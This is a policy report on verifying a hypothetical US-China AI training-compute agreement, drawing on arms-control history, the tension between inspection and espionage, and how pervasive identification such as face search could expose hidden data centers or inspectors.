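# AI Identification and the Verification of International AI Agreements: Inspectors, Informants and Hidden Data Centers

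## What an AI treaty would have to verify

An international AI agreement is a promise between states to limit, or at least disclose, some of their AI work. Such promises are hard to take on trust. When an interviewer asked US Vice President JD Vance whether the United States would consider pausing its most advanced AI development, he said he did not know, because China might not pause too. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* cites this exchange as a reason any deal needs verification. Verification means checking whether the parties do what they promised. Monitoring supplies the evidence from inspections, satellite images, records and insiders' testimony, which governments then judge.

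Much of that evidence now comes from pervasive identification, the ability to link people, objects and places to identities by using AI to combine and analyze camera footage, device signals, records and text. An analyst with enough of this material can work out who a person is, where a chip is or what a building is used for. Under an AI agreement, this ability can expose a government running a secret AI project, but also the inspector, informant or intelligence officer looking for it.

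### The reference agreement

Proposals for AI treaties differ widely, so this report uses one as its reference agreement from here on. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes a bargain between the United States and China in which each state must declare in advance any training run that uses more than a set amount of computation on covered chips, meaning the types of chip listed in the agreement. Undeclared runs above that amount are banned, and declared runs go ahead under monitoring.

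In Daley's version, national law would require AI laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large computing clusters to keep records that nobody can alter without leaving a trace. A jointly controlled technical secretariat would receive narrow reports on chip use and compare them with chip inventories. If the evidence suggested a breach, the secretariat would request managed access, a set of rules that lets inspectors answer a compliance question while the host protects unrelated secrets. The two governments would agree in advance what counts as a serious breach and what the consequences would be.

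Under this agreement, both countries could keep building more powerful AI, but each would have warning of what the other was doing. This is weaker than a cap on capability, and perhaps easier to agree on for that reason. Daley thinks such an agreement is plausible if both governments expect to keep developing AI and neither expects a short lead to become a lasting monopoly. If a large lead did confer lasting dominance, the leader would have little reason to sign, however good the monitoring was. Limiting the agreement to two countries is also a simplification, since other states host relevant chips and cloud services and would have to cooperate.

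### Why computation is the thing to monitor

A modern AI model consists of a very large set of numbers called parameters. To train it, developers run data through the model, measure the error in the output, adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeat this an enormous number of times. Engineers count the total arithmetic in floating-point operations (FLOP) and measure a machine's speed in operations per second (FLOP/s).

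Ordinary processors are too slow for the largest runs, so developers use AI chips, which carry out many multiplications in parallel. Analysts often compare AI chips by converting them to H100-equivalents, a unit based on Nvidia's H100 chip. Developers install these chips by the thousand in data centers, buildings that supply them with electricity, cooling and fast interconnections. Ten thousand H100-equivalents draw about 10 megawatts.

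The size of a training run is the number of chips multiplied by the speed each achieves and the length of the run. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at the numerical precision common in training, and a well-managed run achieves perhaps 40 percent of that. Ten thousand H100s would therefore perform 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. A thousand H100s would take about 290 days.

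Computation is attractive to treaty designers because an engineer can carry an algorithm or a dataset out of a building on a small drive, but not ten thousand chips and their power supply. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) argues that such an agreement is feasible because AI chips are expensive and specialized, advanced development takes thousands of them, and few companies can make them. A large training run can also produce evidence while it is still going on. Daley observes that discovery gives the other side information but no warning once a developer has finished a model and copied it.

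Computation remains a stand-in for what a model can do, which is what governments worry about, and the relation between the two keeps shifting. Better algorithms get more capability from the same number of operations, so a run that stays within the limit may produce a model that the limit was meant to prevent. Reasoning models improve their answers by computing for longer when they are used, and Daley notes that this can bring new capabilities without a new training run. A developer might also divide a run among several companies or countries so that none exceeds the limit alone. Daley concludes that training compute is defensible in the near term but "not a permanent proxy", and that what is monitored will have to change as the technology does.

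Because of this problem, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit that regards superhuman AI as an extinction risk, also propose restrictions on research. Their draft would forbid some work on AI algorithms, along with research that undermines verification. Counting chips can't detect this research, so the draft uses interviews and whistleblowers instead. As computation becomes a weaker proxy, a treaty therefore has to depend more on what people know and are willing to tell.

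### Where the proposed treaties draw the line

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying or enforcing AI agreements. Four of them, all from 2025, name thresholds: the draft by Scher and colleagues, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. These four go further than the reference agreement because they ban the largest training runs outright.

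| Proposal | Ban on training runs above | Licensing or monitoring of runs above | Limits on computing clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | Monitoring above 16 H100-equivalents |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | None stated | None stated |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | License above 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, ban above 10¹⁹ |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | License above 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, ban above 10²⁰ |

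The highest ban threshold is a thousand times the lowest, and the choice of threshold largely determines how hard verification will be. At the speeds given above, a cheater with 10,000 hidden H100s would need almost eight years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP but only three days to reach 10²⁴. Even 1,000 hidden chips would reach 10²⁴ in a month. A high threshold is therefore much easier to police, but it also permits much more training. Scher and colleagues chose a low one because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous. They estimate that two well-known models of 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, took about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would put both above their threshold. They also set a limit of 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities, which suits the low threshold because 16 chips would take about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations.

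Koopmanschap and Barten identify two trends that would make a limit on computation harder to verify over time. Algorithmic progress lowers the computation needed for a dangerous capability, so the limit has to come down to keep covering it. Meanwhile, better hardware and methods for training across slow connections let the same amount of computation fit into smaller or more scattered facilities. Verification that is feasible in the first year of a treaty may therefore no longer be feasible in the fifth.

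### Three tasks for the verifier

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any computing capacity large enough to break the agreement must be under control, and from this they derive three tasks:

- Prevent misuse of the chips that are already under monitoring.
- Bring every newly made chip into a monitored facility.
- Find existing capacity that nobody has declared.

If cameras, power measurements and inspectors leave doubt about what a facility is doing with monitored chips, its operator can cut the electricity, which is a crude but dependable last resort. Lowering the treaty's threshold makes this control harder, because more sites and actors could then violate the treaty, but the control still works. Governments could also, in the worst case, halt the production of new chips, because so few companies make the essential parts and machines. Koopmanschap and Barten judge a secret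 factory for advanced AI chips infeasible today.

Hidden capacity has no such fallback, since inspectors can't switch off a data center they haven't found. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden data centers to be the first part of verification to fail as the threshold falls. They expect facilities to be mostly visible from outside down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and much harder to tell from ordinary buildings below that. The search is a single task at the start of the treaty if control of new chips works perfectly, but it has to continue indefinitely if chips leak. Of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips, Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million would remain unaccounted for after investigators had traced the rest to their owners.

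The proposals give less attention to finding hidden facilities than to the other verification tasks. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, neither Al Ramiah and colleagues nor Aguirre includes any measure for finding them, although both set limits that a hidden facility could break. Koopmanschap and Barten themselves assume that each country carries out its controls honestly, and do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. This gap matters because a government hiding chips from a rival controls the police and tax office that a company hiding chips would have to fear.

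### Six layers, three of them human

The means of verification come from a wider literature, which Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, organize into six layers. They ask how states could check rules on activities that occupy thousands of AI chips for months, and they divide the problem into declared compute, where the verifier must establish that a state's reports are true, and undeclared compute, where the verifier must establish that there is nothing more to report. The layers are:

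1. security features built into the AI chips
2. network taps that intercept the data passing between chips
3. analog sensors that measure, for example, power use
4. whistleblower programs
5. interviews of personnel
6. national intelligence activities

The last three layers depend on people. Baker and colleagues hold that any one layer, if fully built, could verify compliance by itself, and that several together would compensate for one another's failures. But when they wrote in July 2025, many of the technologies for the first three layers did not exist or had never faced a determined attacker. They expected that chips, taps and sensors could be circumvented until research had advanced substantially. A year later, Daley still called it conjecture whether such monitoring could keep a state's compliance data separate from its other secrets against a hostile government.

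The human layers of verification, informants and employee interviews, require no new inventions, because states have used both for as long as there have been treaties to check. But nobody can predict how well they will work. Whistleblowing depends on how many people know of a violation and how loyal they are, and interviews depend on how well the employees can lie.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that unapproved training runs would be extremely difficult to conduct unnoticed if inspectors worked beside the staff of laboratories and data centers, examined the hardware by hand and questioned employees. That is a reasonable expectation for declared sites. But inspectors can only visit sites they know about, and a government that wants to hide a data center will not declare it.

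A treaty signed soon would depend heavily on people, and pervasive identification is best at finding people. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, five include protections for whistleblowers, four include human intelligence or interviews, and two would monitor where AI researchers work. That last measure would use pervasive identification to help verify the treaty. If a group of chip engineers drops out of public view and their phones begin to appear each morning at a supposed warehouse, an analyst has a reason to look at the warehouse. The host government can also use pervasive identification to investigate which of those engineers met a foreign diplomat, where an inspector went after dinner, and whose writing style matches an anonymous report.

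The FBI uses the term "ubiquitous technical surveillance" for mass data collection and analysis that connects people to things, events or locations. A US Justice Department audit criticized the bureau's weak defenses against it. A state under verification can use street cameras, telephone networks and border records on its own territory, while a foreign verifier has satellites, purchased data and whatever people choose to pass on. Whether identification helps those searching more than those hiding therefore depends on who holds which data, and may differ between channels of verification.

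### The diplomatic position in December 2026

Diplomacy remains far from the reference agreement. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold talks on AI in November. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reported no major breakthroughs, though some experts thought the working groups could keep problems from escalating. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would also cover methods for testing advanced models (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026). The talks involve no commitment to slow AI development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that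 neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping went a little further at their meeting in Shenzhen later that month. According to Bessent, they agreed that AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen noted that neither side had explained how this would work (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The promise would be unusually hard to verify because it concerns a step in a chain of command, which satellites can't photograph as they can a data center.

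In the same week, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in foreign data centers that Chinese companies rent. Those controls would complicate the reference agreement, because a complete Chinese inventory would have to list any chips brought into China in violation of US law. The owners of those chips would have strong reason to leave them out.

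Britain has the broadest current proposal. The UK Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), announced on November 30 that Prime Minister Andy Burnham would use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. It would have four guardrails: human control over AI systems, openness about risks and incidents, independent expert checks on how developers manage those risks, and use of AI for the public good and not by bad actors. The third is the closest to verification, but it would have experts check developers, whereas a treaty needs states to check each other. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham wants international agreement before a dedicated British law.

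As of December 5, 2026, no binding international agreement limits the training of AI models and gives its parties the means to verify compliance. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) oppose such limits in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*. They start from AI's potential to amplify a state's power, which is also the reason a government might cheat. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, worry instead that AI laboratories can alter global security faster than states can design rules. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Britain's AI Security Institute plans to publish details of new international standards before then, but AsiaOne lists tariffs as the two presidents' unfinished business.

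## How arms control has traded inspection against espionage

States rarely sign arms control agreements, even though an agreement would save both sides the cost of an arms race. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that fear of secret cheating, the usual explanation, is incomplete. Enough inspectors in enough buildings would make it impossible to arm in secret, so a full explanation must also cover why states refuse to let inspectors in.

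An inspector who can confirm that a military base holds no banned missiles may also learn how to attack the base. A 1951 CIA report noted that more thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviet Union to hide weapons but would also expose more American secrets. It recommended limiting inspections, even though nothing else could establish Soviet compliance.

### The range between assurance and exposure

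In Coe and Vaynman's mathematical model, one state might arm in secret, while another watches it and can respond with sanctions, war or weapons of its own. The watching state depends on spies, intercepted communications and satellites if the other keeps its territory closed. If the other opens up, inspectors and official reports improve the watching state's chance of noticing a violation.

An agreement without inspectors holds if the potential cheater expects to lose at least as much from being caught as it expects to gain from new weapons. This sets a minimum quality of monitoring, which is higher if a state could build the weapons quickly or if the weapons would greatly change the balance of power. If spies and satellites fall short of that minimum, the agreement needs inspectors, but they must not learn so much that their government would do better to break the agreement and exploit what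 they found. That limit sets a maximum, and an agreement with inspectors is possible only if the minimum does not exceed it.

For example, suppose country B promises country A not to arm, the deal is worth 20 points more to B than an arms race, and B would gain another 30 by arming undetected. If A catches B, the deal collapses and B loses its 20. With a chance *p* of detection, B's expected gain from cheating is 30(1 − *p*) − 20*p*, or 30 − 50*p*. This is zero at *p* = 0.6, so A needs monitoring that would catch a violation at least 60 percent of the time.

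Country A might break the deal too. Keeping it is worth 12 points to A. A also learns about B's defenses from inspections, and with a detection chance of *p*, this knowledge would be worth 15*p* points if A attacked or started arming. A has no reason to do so as long as 15*p* is at most 12, so *p* can be as high as 0.8. Any detection chance between 60 and 80 percent therefore suits both countries. But if the inspectors have to work inside B's military headquarters, what they learn might be worth 24*p*. The maximum then drops to 50 percent, below the 60 percent A needs, so no level of inspection is both good enough for A and safe enough for B.

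| Situation | B's gain from undetected cheating | Value to A of what inspectors learn | Minimum monitoring | Maximum monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections reveal little else | 30 | 15*p* | 60% | 80% |
| Inspections reveal a lot | 30 | 24*p* | 60% | 50% |
| Inspections reveal a lot, but cheating gains less | 15 | 24*p* | 43% | 50% |

In the last row, B has less to gain, perhaps because the weapon takes years to build, and a narrow range reappears. Better satellites would also help, because A would not need inspectors if it could reach 60 percent from orbit.

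If inspectors learned nothing of military value, there would be no maximum level of monitoring. Coe and Vaynman prove that a deal would then always be possible, however tempting cheating was, and that monitoring would never have to be perfect. In the example, a larger prize for cheating pushes the minimum level toward 100 percent without reaching it. So the danger of a weapon does not by itself rule out an agreement, and the secrets kept near the weapon matter as much.

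The model leaves out false alarms. Coe and Vaynman think that a modest number would not change their results but that many would, because a state that expects punishment even when it complies has less reason to comply. This is a concern for an AI agreement that relies on software to search thousands of industrial buildings for hidden chips. The model also assumes that both governments know the payoffs, but in practice each has to guess what the other could do with a piece of information.

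Coe and Vaynman test the argument on Iraq after the Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War superpowers. These cases are important because the rivalries account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but that figure doesn't measure how much of the spending this problem caused.

### Which technologies states have managed to limit

Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, argues that better sensors only sometimes make agreements easier, and asks three questions about any new technology. The first is whether it lets a state monitor its rival without the rival's help, which reduces the need for inspectors. The second is whether the monitor can demonstrate control over the information it collects, which makes inspections safer to accept. (Daley's idea of filterability builds on this question.) The third is whether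 the technology makes violations easier to hide. AI can have several of these effects at once, since a program that finds undeclared data centers in satellite images can also find air defenses.

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, look instead at the technology that states want to limit. Nearly every such technology has civilian uses, so they measure two properties that affect how hard it is to verify limits on it. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. It depends on the technology's physical features, how developers make it, where and how its owners deploy it, and how fast a civilian version could become a military one. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, which depends partly on how cheap it is. When distinguishability is low, a verifier has to look more closely, which reveals more about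 the rest of the military and the economy if integration is high.

They classified 24 military technologies and examined the attempts to control them. The results fall into four groups.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles from about 1970: agreements with various kinds of monitoring | Warships, aircraft, armored vehicles: agreements that relied on intelligence or restricted inspections |
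| **Military use hard to distinguish** | Nuclear technology: a narrow ban with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons, modern biotechnology, satellites since 1970: almost no agreements |

Nuclear technology shows how a state can accept close inspection. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so satellites can locate the plant but cannot show what it is for. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty therefore relies on inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). West German officials worried in 1967 that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets. But a nuclear plant is separate from most of a country's armed forces, and the officials raised no wider military objection. They also saw an advantage in Moscow confirming that West Germany was not building a bomb.

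Arms control fared worse with satellites, where three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. By the 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Soviet negotiators asked to include the US Space Shuttle in the ban, and the Americans struggled to find a way to prove it was harmless. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify, and that inspections could reveal too much about American military and civilian systems.

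Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into what they call the "dead zone", along with satellites and cyber weapons. They suggest that states regulate how others use AI instead of trying to limit who has it, though a state could then respond to a violation only after the damage was done. Their forecast is persuasive for AI software, which has many uses and whose purpose is hard to determine from its code. It fits the reference agreement less well, because that agreement concerns large training runs on thousands of chips. Vaynman and Volpe excluded microprocessors and other components from their data, so their results are not direct evidence about chips. However, they add that most of the technologies they excluded would also be hard to distinguish and widely used, and that no international agreement limits them.

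Daley places computing clusters somewhere between missile silos and biotechnology. A large cluster is a conspicuous industrial site, but its machines may serve commercial products, permitted research, intelligence analysis and military programs. An outside observer may therefore find the building and still not know whether the training run inside is legal.

### Watching from outside

States have had the most success with limits they could check without entering each other's territory. The Washington and London naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 capped the size and number of large warships without providing for inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so governments could check compliance through spies and newspapers. The same governments could not agree to limit armies and air forces, because a factory that made civilian aircraft could soon make bombers, and only inspectors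 could have kept track of the switch.

Britain opposed such inspections partly because they would have shown how weak it was. According to the British cabinet papers that Coe and Vaynman quote, the navy's political head feared exposing the "bareness of the cupboard". France might then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. Governments may have the same worry about AI, so a state that refuses access to its data centers might be hiding either a violation or how far behind it is.

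During the Cold War, satellites took over much of the work that spies had done in the shipyards. *Technology and politics*, a chapter from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes how the Soviet Union came to accept them. The Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane in 1960 and at first considered photography from orbit just as illegal. It dropped this objection in 1963 without explanation, probably because Soviet officials had realized how useful their own satellites would be. American silence also helped, because no president admitted until 1978 that the United States was photographing Soviet territory from space.

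The two countries turned this tolerance into rules in 1972, in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty on missile defenses and the SALT I agreement on strategic missiles. Each promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means, the satellites and other remote sensors that a state uses to monitor an agreement from outside. Each also promised not to impede verification through deliberate concealment. But neither agreement defined national technical means. The United States didn't want to list its secret sensors, and feared that any sensor left off the list would lose protection. American negotiators also believed that the Soviet Union would not recognize US listening posts in third countries.

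These rules protected verification but not spying, although the same instruments did both. The problem became acute with telemetry, the measurements that a missile transmits to its makers during a test flight. Telemetry helped each side estimate the payloads of the other's missiles, which the SALT II treaty of 1979 limited, and their accuracy, which it did not. The treaty allowed a state to encrypt telemetry except where this impeded verification. The Soviet Union had begun encrypting in the mid-1970s, after its spies learned how much American satellites could pick up. In 1984 President Reagan accused it of breaking the rule, although the United States had never ratified the treaty.

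SIPRI suggests that states accepted satellite photography partly because they could do little to stop it. They would have had to attack the satellite, and camouflage was expensive and unreliable. Encrypting a signal, however, was easy. States apparently find a rule against concealment easiest to keep when concealment is hard anyway. This suggests that an AI agreement could rely more confidently on signs such as power lines and cooling equipment than on network traffic, which data centers routinely encrypt.

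Scholars disagree about what made SALT I possible. In 1964 the United States proposed a missile freeze with inspections, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the Americans no longer insisted on inspections. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Vaynman, writing with Volpe, later gave more weight to changes in the rockets. In the early 1960s military missiles and civilian space rockets used similar launch pads. Then the civilian rockets grew larger and stayed at well-known sites, while the military ones moved into hardened silos, and by 1971 US intelligence could easily tell them apart.

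Both explanations can be right, since an analyst needs a clear picture with something recognizable in it. The second is more useful in drafting a treaty, which can't improve satellites but can require states to make permitted and prohibited activities look different, for instance by keeping covered chips in separate buildings.

### Letting inspectors in

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned missiles that were small and moved on trucks, so satellites could not reliably count them. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections of almost any missile facility at any time. The Soviet Union refused. American officials then worked out what Soviet inspectors would see in US factories, including stealth technology and radar, and concluded that they could not accept their own proposal either.

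The second round, from 1985 to 1987, produced narrower inspection rights. Each country could station resident inspectors outside one missile plant in the other, at Votkinsk in the Soviet Union and Magna in Utah, for up to 13 years. The Soviet Union still made a permitted missile at Votkinsk, so the Americans devised a sensor to show whether a missile leaving the plant was the banned type without revealing the permitted missile's design. Both sides understood that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations. Inspections would also end after a set period, which Vaynman and Volpe see as another way to limit what inspectors could learn.

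The INF Treaty is probably the best evidence for Coe and Vaynman's argument. Inspections delayed the treaty, since the negotiators were still arguing about them after settling the limits on missiles. Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power between the two rounds of negotiations. Soviet leaders now decided that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence, and that inspectors would embarrass the army without weakening it. The secrets in the factories had not changed much, but the leaders now considered them less valuable, perhaps partly because they wanted better relations.

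For chemical weapons, the main resistance to inspection came from business. Armed forces made little other use of the technology, but chemical plants supply much of the civilian economy, and companies pressed the negotiators of the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention to protect trade secrets. The convention allows challenge inspections, which are short-notice inspections of any site that another member suspects, declared or not. In return, a system called managed access lets the host cover sensitive equipment, log off computers, limit sample tests to chemicals the convention covers, and have inspectors choose a random sample of buildings. A host that withholds full access must make every reasonable effort to answer the suspicion in another way.

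No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention requested a challenge inspection in its first 25 years, so its rules on managed access have never been tested against a government hiding a violation at the suspected site. The rules are carefully designed, but an AI agreement that adopted them would have no track record to rely on in that situation, which is the one that matters most.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no standing verification system. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, as Daley points out, and the factory around it may be full of valuable processes unrelated to weapons. Negotiations on a verification protocol collapsed in 2001, partly because of the technology and partly because governments disagreed over commercial confidentiality, defensive research and export controls.

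Vaynman and Volpe count the weakness of this convention as support for their theory. That is a little too convenient, because either a weak agreement or no agreement would then confirm their prediction. Still, the convention is a useful warning that governments can ban a technology in the "dead zone" but may have no reliable way of knowing whether anyone obeys.

### When inspections served as cover

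After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations sent inspectors to Iraq to confirm that it had given up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programs. Satellites and spies were not enough, because Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear work before the war and kept hiding most of its biological program until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel. By 1996 Iraq had suspended the programs and planned to resume them once sanctions ended. But it kept obstructing inspectors, and in 2003 the United States invaded to end the programs, which were no longer running.

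Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, attribute the obstruction to Saddam's fear for his life. At the time, the United States was secretly helping his opponents try to overthrow him. The CIA penetrated the UN inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people planning a coup. Saddam's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The Special Security Office was responsible for both concealing the weapons programs and protecting Saddam. Nearly all the inspections that Iraq obstructed involved places like these, and in captured recordings Saddam and his officials discuss the threat to the regime's security.

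Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq had weapons to hide. Some intelligence analysts suggested the other explanation, without much effect. US intelligence concluded in 2002, almost entirely on presumption, that the programs were continuing. Iraq was known to be good at concealment, so the lack of direct evidence did not seem surprising.

Coe and Vaynman claim that, without this conflict between transparency and security, Iraq would have accepted full inspections and avoided war. This is harder to believe, because a government that wanted Saddam gone might have found another reason to invade even if inspectors had found nothing. They also answer the objection that no inspection can prove a weapons program doesn't exist, citing the Iraq Survey Group, which established the facts after the invasion at modest cost. But that group worked in an occupied country whose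 government had fallen, and no treaty could offer those conditions.

Iraq also weakens the hope that a neutral inspector could avoid the problem. In principle, a third party could look at everything and report only whether the host had complied, and the UN teams were meant to do this. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* (2026) proposes that Australia contribute to a multilateral AI verification body because it has no leading AI laboratories, and a country that does might use inspections to steal its rivals' methods. *AI needs trust* concedes that Beijing is unlikely to regard a US ally as neutral. After Iraq, China could reasonably worry about what Australian inspectors would tell Washington.

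### Who decides what is adequate

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so some suspicious tremors would need an on-site inspection. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. They also disagreed about procedures and treaty language, and the talks failed. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the only kind that needed inspectors.

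The dispute over numbers reflected an older disagreement. The Americans, as SIPRI puts it, saw a promise to disarm as an empty gesture without adequate control, while the Soviet Union regarded verification without disarmament as a form of espionage. But Khrushchev had accepted inspections in principle, and four more visits a year would not have greatly changed what the Americans knew about his country. Neither number, as Daley remarks, came from a seismologist, and each reflected a government's political judgment about how much doubt it could accept.

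The historian Nancy Gallagher treats such judgments as a political problem in their own right. Her study *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980* (1990) finds that states agreed on verification when the important players, at home and abroad, wanted an agreement and thought that checking it would not be too burdensome. Players who did not want an agreement made the technical difficulties worse to block one. Opponents of a test ban stressed that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. This was physically possible, but how practical it was depended on the geology, the difficulty of digging the cavity unnoticed, and whatever other traces the test left, and each camp chose the assumptions that suited it.

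*The politics of verification* (1993) describes similar tactics in later talks on nuclear testing. Opponents of a test ban misrepresented the uncertainty in American monitoring and then called it a fatal flaw in seismic verification. In this account, the main obstacle was that several US administrations did not want further restrictions, even verifiable ones.

Coe and Vaynman would reply that politicians can exploit doubts about verification only because inspections intrusive enough to satisfy the skeptics would reveal too much. That is plausible for INF and Iraq, but it explains the quarrel over three or seven inspections much less well. More likely, the risk of espionage limits the inspections that governments can offer each other, and domestic politics determines whether those inspections are considered sufficient. A New Books Network summary of Vaynman's book *Enemies in Agreement* (2026)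 indicates that Vaynman, too, now gives domestic politics a larger role, arguing that uncertainty after a change of leader or during social unrest can make arms control possible.

The same argument would begin as soon as anyone proposed a limit on AI training. Negotiators would have to decide how large a secret training run monitors must be able to detect, how quickly, and with what probability. Engineers can estimate what each answer would require, but they cannot say whether a 10 percent chance of missing a violation is acceptable. Opponents of the treaty would be able to think of a way to evade any monitoring system, and supporters would have to show that evasion would be difficult and risky in practice.

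### Where the nuclear comparison stops

Panda and McKeon (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, separate two kinds of nuclear verification that people writing about AI treaties often treat as one. The IAEA checks activity within a state. Its inspectors try to establish in time whether anyone has diverted significant amounts of nuclear material from civilian use. Arms control treaties involve checks between states, where each party judges whether the other has complied. Those checks can be as intrusive as those under the INF Treaty, or entirely remote, like the worldwide network of sensors that detects nuclear tests.

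The reference agreement needs checks on companies' records of chip use and on the government that enforces those checks. IAEA inspections are a reasonable model for checking companies. Checking the government is closer to the contest between Washington and Moscow, in which each side distrusted and spied on the other. Panda and McKeon expect politics to remain the main obstacle in either case, as it has been for nuclear weapons. They also warn that governments facing a powerful technology find it hard to stop planning for the worst. In 2002, worst-case assumptions helped lead American intelligence agencies to conclude wrongly that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction.

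A more serious objection to the comparison is that some nuclear agreements rested partly on each superpower's ability to destroy the other, so a few hidden missiles would not have changed much. Daley observes that AI may offer no comparable balance if a lead proves lasting. In the numerical example, if undetected cheating were worth 980 points to B instead of 30, A would need a 98 percent chance of catching it. B could safely accept such close inspections only if they revealed almost nothing besides cheating.

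The objection is strongest against a complete ban. Coe and Vaynman note that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because one hidden bomb matters less when everyone has some. By the same reasoning, a cheater would gain less under the reference agreement, in which both countries keep training large models, than under a ban. Vaynman and Volpe accept that parity may be a condition for arms control, and note that China seems unwilling to discuss limits on nuclear weapons until it has caught up with the United States. But they think some weapons would remain much harder to limit than others even between equals.

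New START, the last treaty that bound the United States and Russia to transparency about their strategic nuclear forces, expired on February 5, 2026 (Rakotoarimanga, 2026, *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification*). People designing AI inspections will therefore learn more from former inspectors and old treaties than from current practice between the great powers.

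## How people are identified from faces, devices, records and writing

The old treaties offer little guidance on how easily governments can now identify people. A Cold War security service needed a team to follow a foreign inspector and learn whom the inspector met. Software can now do much of that work using data that cameras, phone networks and websites already collect. A verifier can use the same methods to look for the staff of a hidden data center. The success of either search depends on the quality of the data and on how many other people the software has to rule out.

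### How a face search works

A face search compares a photograph of an unknown person, called the probe, with a gallery of stored photographs, usually of people whose names the system's owner knows. A neural network first turns each face into a template, which is a long list of numbers. Developers train the network to produce similar templates from photographs of the same person and different templates from photographs of different people. A second program compares the probe's template with every template in the gallery and gives each pair a similarity score. The system reports a match if the highest score reaches a threshold chosen by the owner.

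*State of the Art in Biometrics*, by Grother, Ngan and Watson of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), illustrates this with a search in which the best candidate, Addis, scores 0.82 and the next, Bob, scores 0.44. The system would report Addis if the threshold were 0.7 and nobody if it were 0.9. A score of 0.82 does not mean an 82 percent chance that the person is Addis. Developers choose their own scales. NIST runs the best-known tests of face recognition, and its *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) mentions some scales that run from 0 to 1 and others that run from 300 to 10,000.

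A search can go wrong in two ways. In a miss, the person is in the gallery but their entry scores below the threshold. In a false alarm, the person is not in the gallery but someone else's entry reaches the threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses, so the system's owner usually decides how many false alarms are tolerable and accepts the resulting misses. Detectives can skip the threshold and review the most similar faces themselves, but an automatic boarding gate needs a strict threshold because people seldom check its decisions.

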